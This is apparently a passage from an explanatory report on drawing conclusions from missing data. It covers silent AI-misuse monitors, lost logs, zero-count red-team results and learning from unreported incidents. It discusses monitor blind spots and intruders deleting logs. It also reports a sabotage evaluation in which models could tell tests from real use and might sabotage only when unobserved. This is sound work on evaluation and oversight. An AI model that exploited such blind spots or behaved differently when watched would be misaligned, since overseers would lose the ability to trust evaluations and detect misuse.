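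A list can also make a reviewer worse at noticing what isn't on it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a small lung growth and something more dangerous, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing the lung. When told to report all significant findings, the models almost always mentioned the danger. When asked for a detailed work-up of the growth, GPT-4o mentioned the danger in 8% of cases, and the best of the four models in 53%. Shin cites a similar result for people, in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye. The effect varied widely between models, and one leading model in the study largely avoided it.

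In a further test with 24 cases, a separate model given an open-ended instruction recovered every finding that the first model had left out. A difference in the tasks may explain why this worked when open questions about clinical notes failed. Shin asked the model what was significant in a case, and the dangerous finding was in the text, whereas the judges of clinical notes had to say what a note lacked.

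An auditor can use both results by asking the open question about the source material instead of the report. On the ward, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the list would read the system logs for 3 and 4 March and write down everything that seems important. If the logs show that the model's alerts to the night team also stopped, the auditor adds that to the list and checks whether the report mentions it. If no source recorded that the alerts stopped, neither the list nor the second reviewer will reveal it.

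## Drawing conclusions from silent logs and missing incident reports

When a log contains no alerts, perhaps nothing happened, but the monitor may have failed to detect something, or an alert may have been lost before it reached the log. Unlike a gap in a document, missing alerts have no author to ask, so the auditor has to judge how likely each explanation is before concluding that nothing happened.

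### How far a silent monitor lowers the risk

Suppose a company monitors how people use its AI model. The monitor flags 80% of the sessions in which someone misuses the model and 5% of ordinary ones, and 1% of all sessions involve misuse. Of 10,000 sessions, 100 then involve misuse and 9,900 are ordinary. The monitor leaves 20 misuse sessions and 9,405 ordinary ones unflagged, so the probability of misuse in an unflagged session is

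20 / (20 + 9,405) = 0.21%

As with a missing lactate test, a likelihood ratio measures how much the absence should change the estimate. Here the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, so silence cuts the estimated risk to about a fifth of what it was.

Suppose some logs disappear before the monitor reads them, and reviewers can't tell a session whose log is missing from one the monitor read and didn't flag.

| Logs lost | Misuse sessions without a flag | Ordinary sessions without a flag | Risk of misuse if there is no flag |
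|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 9,405 | 0.21% |
| 10% of all logs | 28 | 9,455 | 0.30% |
| Half the misuse logs, 10% of the others | 60 | 9,455 | 0.63% |

The company loses almost the same share of its logs in the last two rows, 10% and 10.4%, but the risk more than doubles, so the cause of the loss matters as much as its rate. A full disk probably loses logs more or less at random, but an intruder deletes the logs that show the intrusion. Software that drops very long sessions will also lose a larger share of the misuse if misuse tends to take longer.

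The auditor can do better by storing "no log" and "no flag" as separate values. In the last row, 50 of the 1,040 sessions without a log involve misuse, or 4.8%. The risk is 0.12% for sessions with an intact log and no flag, and 8.2% for flagged sessions. Misuse is therefore more than half as likely in a session without a log as in a flagged one. If logs were lost at random, sessions without a log would have the ordinary 1% risk.

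Too much silence is also a warning sign, like a day without any lactate results on the ward. This monitor should flag 5.75% of all sessions, mostly by mistake, so the chance of no flags in 200 independent sessions is about 1 in 140,000. A monitor that never raised false alarms would be harder to check this way, because it would usually be silent whether or not it worked.

### The rule of three

Often the auditor doesn't know how common an event is and has only a count of zero. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

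(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof that a technique is safe.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule to plan a study of a painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 / 1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size, so they added a comparison group. Zero cases would have been so unlikely that the first step would have been to check whether anyone was recording them.

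The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an automated evaluator let through no false signals in a test on 20 components. The exact upper limit on the error rate is then 13.9%, and the approximation gives 15%. The paper claims only that the error rate is below that limit under the test's sampling conditions, and explicitly does not claim that the evaluator has no false positives.

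The limit is also easily misread as meaning that there is a 95% probability the true rate is lower. To calculate that probability, the auditor needs a prior, which is a belief about the rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors meant to be neutral can conflict when the count is zero. After 520 clean trials, for instance, two standard neutral priors give average estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%. They recommend using what is known about similar cases. They also warn that a cautious upper limit can lead to a bad decision if someone later treats it as the best estimate.

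### When a developer reports no cases

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how common a harmful behaviour could be when a developer's test finds no cases of it. For a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, the upper limit is 0.57%, or about one case in 174. If the product handled a million similar requests a day, the clean result would be compatible with up to about 5,700 cases a day.

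That figure assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as

520 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 274

independent ones, and the limit rises to about 1.1%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. A human tester who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred.

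The test also has to catch the behaviour when it occurs. If a grader notices only a quarter of harmful answers, the limit becomes 3 / (520 × 0.25), or 2.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. For AI tests, Kaur recommends a positive control, in which the same procedure is run on a model known to have the behaviour. Without one, auditors don't know how often the procedure would detect the behaviour.

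Even a perfect grader measures the rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. If real users ask different things, the limit doesn't apply to them without a further argument that their prompts are like the test prompts.

Still, Kaur argues against dismissing clean results. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model misbehaves in 1% of cases or 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no misbehaviour shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. A clean benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common harms but nearly worthless for rare ones, which may matter most. Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to judge how strong the evidence is. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number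 of trials.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers looked for sabotage of safety research and found no instances. Their summary doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't use it to calculate an upper limit on the rate of sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people read a subset of those and found only false alarms. It remains uncertain how well the grader catches real sabotage because, as Souly and colleagues note, a grader is hard to tune without confirmed cases.

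The researchers call the result initial evidence and acknowledge its weaknesses. A model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. At least two of the models could also tell the sabotage tests from records of real use when asked to, so it is less certain that they would behave the same way outside a test.

Tests can also be too small to reveal rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. Their method gets more information from each clean test. A query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and they estimate that chance by sampling many answers or using the model's output probabilities. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to the far larger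 number expected in use, much as engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

In a test that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the test, and they assume that later queries come from the same source. An auditor could use them to decide where to test further, but they don't guarantee what the risk will be.

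### Turning silence into a signal

Engineers can design a log so that a fault in the monitor leaves a trace. The simplest method is a heartbeat, a routine message that the monitor sends at fixed intervals. If it sends one every minute and only 1,380 of a day's 1,440 messages arrive, the absence of alerts during the other 60 minutes is not evidence that nothing happened. A heartbeat shows that the monitor is running and connected, but not that it can still recognise misuse. It should travel by the same route as real alerts, or it can keep arriving after the alert channel has failed.

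Sequence numbers reveal individual losses. If message 1,043 directly follows message 1,041, message 1,042 is missing. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies a way to detect missing messages in a common type of system log, using signatures that also guard against forged or altered messages. Without such protection, an intruder who can delete a message may be able to renumber the rest. Numbering alone also misses losses at the end of a log, because no later message exposes the gap, but a heartbeat covers that case.

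Neither device detects an event that the monitor never recognised. To check for such misses, the auditor can plant test events, such as 50 staged misuse sessions that the people on duty don't know about. If the monitor works as described, about 40 alerts should reach the reviewers. If only 20 do, the system is losing about half of the expected alerts somewhere, as in the last row of the table. The staged sessions have to resemble real misuse, including the subtle kind, or the test will overstate how much the system catches. They also need a hidden label so that staff can remove them from the incident statistics afterwards. Staged sessions won't expose an intruder who deletes only their own traces.

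An auditor can catch that by comparing two independent records. If the billing system shows 10,000 sessions and the monitor has logs for 8,960, the auditor knows which 1,040 are missing and can investigate a random sample of them through other sources, such as account histories. Of 200 sampled sessions, about two should involve misuse if the loss was random, and nine or ten if it followed the selective pattern in the table.

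Auditors can use two incomplete records to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose a hospital's incident register lists 40 incidents, a separate review of patient charts finds 50, and 20 appear in both. The register contains 20 of the 50 incidents found in the review, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there were about 100, of which about 30 appear in neither record. The estimate will be too low if serious incidents tend to appear in both records, because the overlap then makes the register look more complete than it is. Records that depend on the same software are a poor choice, since one fault can keep an incident out of both.

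### Places that report no incidents

An auditor faces the same doubt when comparing incident reports from many places. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) describes burglary counts from insurance claims. Some neighbourhoods have a count of zero because nobody broke in, and others because the residents had no insurance. Poorer households may also lack burglar alarms, so the data can make unprotected homes look safe and alarms look less useful than they are.

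One remedy is a zero-inflated model, which allows for both kinds of zero. If a share π of places never report, and incidents elsewhere follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with an average of λ, then

P(no reports) = π + (1 − π) × e^(−λ)

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same risk model and average two incidents each a year, but 30 of them have no way to report incidents. About 39 hospitals will report nothing in a year. Nine or ten of these can report and had no incidents. The other 30 can't report, and about 26 of them had at least one incident, so an auditor who treated all 39 as safe would be wrong about most of them.

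The model can estimate π from the excess of zeros, but the estimate depends on the assumed distribution. If some hospitals are much safer than others, they will also produce extra zeros. The auditor should therefore check whether the silent hospitals have a reporting procedure and whether anyone has ever used it.

In medicine, regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A clinical trial that doesn't mention a side effect might have had no cases or might not have reported them, so *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* used only trials that reported on the side effect in question. This avoids counting a missing report as zero cases, but it could overstate the risk if trial reports mostly mention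 side effects that were observed.

### Monitors that learn from reported incidents

A company may train a new monitor on past sessions, labelling those that someone reported as 1 and all others as 0. The monitor then learns to treat unreported misuse as harmless, just as a model can learn to treat sick patients as healthy when a database stores unrecorded diseases as "no disease". Researchers call the general problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, because an unlabelled case may be either positive or negative.

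Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, found a simple correction. Let y be 1 if a session involves misuse, s be 1 if someone reported it, and x be everything the monitor knows about the session. If people report a constant share c of all misuse and never report an ordinary session, then P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x), and so

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c

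For example, suppose 200 sessions share some suspicious feature, 40 of them involve misuse, and people report 10 of those 40. The monitor learns a risk of 10 / 200, or 5%. The reporting rate c is 10 / 40, or 25%, and dividing by it gives the correct risk of 20%. The correction doesn't change which sessions rank highest, so a team that always reviews the top hundred doesn't need it. But without the correction, a team that investigates every session above 10% would wrongly ignore this whole group.

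A session that nobody has reported is slightly less suspicious than the group as a whole. Elkan and Noto's formula for it is

(1 − c) / c × P(s = 1 | x) / P(s = 0 | x) = 3 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 15.8%

which matches the 30 misuse sessions among the 190 unreported ones. A team can use these probabilities to retrain the monitor, counting each unreported session as partly misuse and partly ordinary. In a database of proteins that Elkan and Noto used as a test, a manual check had found that 348 of 4,906 unlabelled records were in fact positive.

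The difficulty is finding c. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the uncorrected model's output over labelled cases that weren't used in training. In a simulation where the true value was 20%, this gave 19.3% from only 20 labelled cases. But the method requires that the features of a labelled case leave no doubt that it is positive, which isn't true in the example above. If all the reports came from that group, the average output would be 5%, the team would take this for c, and the "corrected" risk would be 100%.

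*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that a missing label can mean that positive cases are rare or that people seldom label them. The labels alone can't show which is true. A group with a 5% reporting rate could have 5% misuse, all of it reported, or 20% misuse, a quarter of it reported. Reviewing a random sample of unreported sessions would distinguish the two.

The correction also assumes that people are equally likely to report every kind of misuse. This is the counterpart of data missing completely at random, and *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, finds that most methods rely on this assumption. It is probably false for incident reports. Suppose blatant and subtle misuse each occur in 40 of 200 sessions, and people report half of the blatant cases but only 5% of the subtle ones. The overall reporting rate is then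 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. After the correction, the monitor estimates the risk as 36% for blatant misuse and 3.6% for subtle misuse, though the true figure is 20% for both.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) allows the reporting rate to depend on recorded features. Dividing each group's figure by its own reporting rate gives 20% for both groups, provided the team can estimate those rates. They are hardest to estimate for subtle misuse, where there are few reports to learn from. If people report none of it, dividing by the reporting rate cannot recover how often it happens.

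### Labels that reviewers leave out

Missing labels can be informative, although they only caused problems in the examples so far. Suppose reviewers label sessions as misuse or ordinary and skip the ones they find hard to judge. On a suspicion scale from 0 to 10, most of the skipped sessions score around 6. A model that accounts for why reviewers skip sessions can infer that misuse and ordinary use are about equally likely near 6, even with few labels there.

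Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, describe when this helps. They use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters, and split it into three parts:

total information = I_CC − γ × I_clr + I_miss

Here I_CC is the information in a fully labelled dataset and γ is the share of labels that are missing. The middle term is the loss from those missing labels, and I_miss is the gain from modelling why they are missing. The gain can exceed the loss, so a partly labelled dataset can produce a better classifier than a fully labelled one. This is most likely when the two classes overlap moderately, labels are scarce, and reviewers' decisions to skip a case depend strongly on how uncertain it is.

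Removing labels can help because the gaps indicate which cases reviewers found difficult, and the fully labelled dataset in this comparison has no record of that. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026) explain this in detail in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification*. A dataset with every label and that record would be at least as informative. Labels that go missing at a constant rate bring no such gain, as *Semi-Supervised Classification with Informative Missing Labels in Weibull Mixture Models* (2026) shows for one family of models.

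The benefit depends on explaining the gaps correctly. If reviewers skip sessions because the text is in a foreign language, a model that treats the skips as signs of ambiguity will put the boundary in the wrong place. A company that wants to use this signal should ask reviewers to record why they skipped a session, which takes a few seconds and removes most of the guesswork.

### What a trainer's silence means

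Some software agents learn from people who reward or punish their actions, but people often do neither. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) examines what an agent should infer from this silence. When a dog trainer gives treats for correct behaviour and otherwise does nothing, withholding a treat signals a mistake, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds signals approval.

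Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is then

- after a correct action: (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋
- after a wrong action: ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

A trainer who mostly gives rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This trainer would stay silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent thought an action was 50% likely to be correct, silence should lower that to 14%. If the trainer mostly punishes and the two μ values are reversed, silence should raise it to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

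Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats that approached from different sides of the screen. In 125 training sessions, people mainly rewarded correct actions, and in 93 they usually responded to both correct and wrong ones. They mainly punished in six sessions and rarely responded in three. Some volunteers came from dog-training groups, which probably raised the number who relied on rewards. Among paid online workers, responding to both correct and wrong actions was much more common.

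An agent that assumes the wrong strategy can do worse than one that ignores silence, because it will treat the trainer's disapproval as praise. Loftin and colleagues therefore built an agent that infers the trainer's strategy. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is correct, it checks whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions or wrong ones. In a study that 26 people completed, this agent needed significantly fewer steps to learn the whole task than one that ignored silence. Both learned the first half about equally fast, presumably because the inferring agent first needs some explicit feedback to work out the trainer's habits.

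Those habits can change during training. In about 7% of sessions in the first volunteer study, people went from mainly rewarding to responding to everything, perhaps because they began to punish the occasional mistake once the dog usually got it right. Later researchers have treated feedback as a judgement of whether an action improves on what the agent already does. Praise then fades as the agent gets better, so silence after a well-practised action may mean that the trainer is satisfied. An agent that still treated silence as disapproval would start to abandon correct behaviour.
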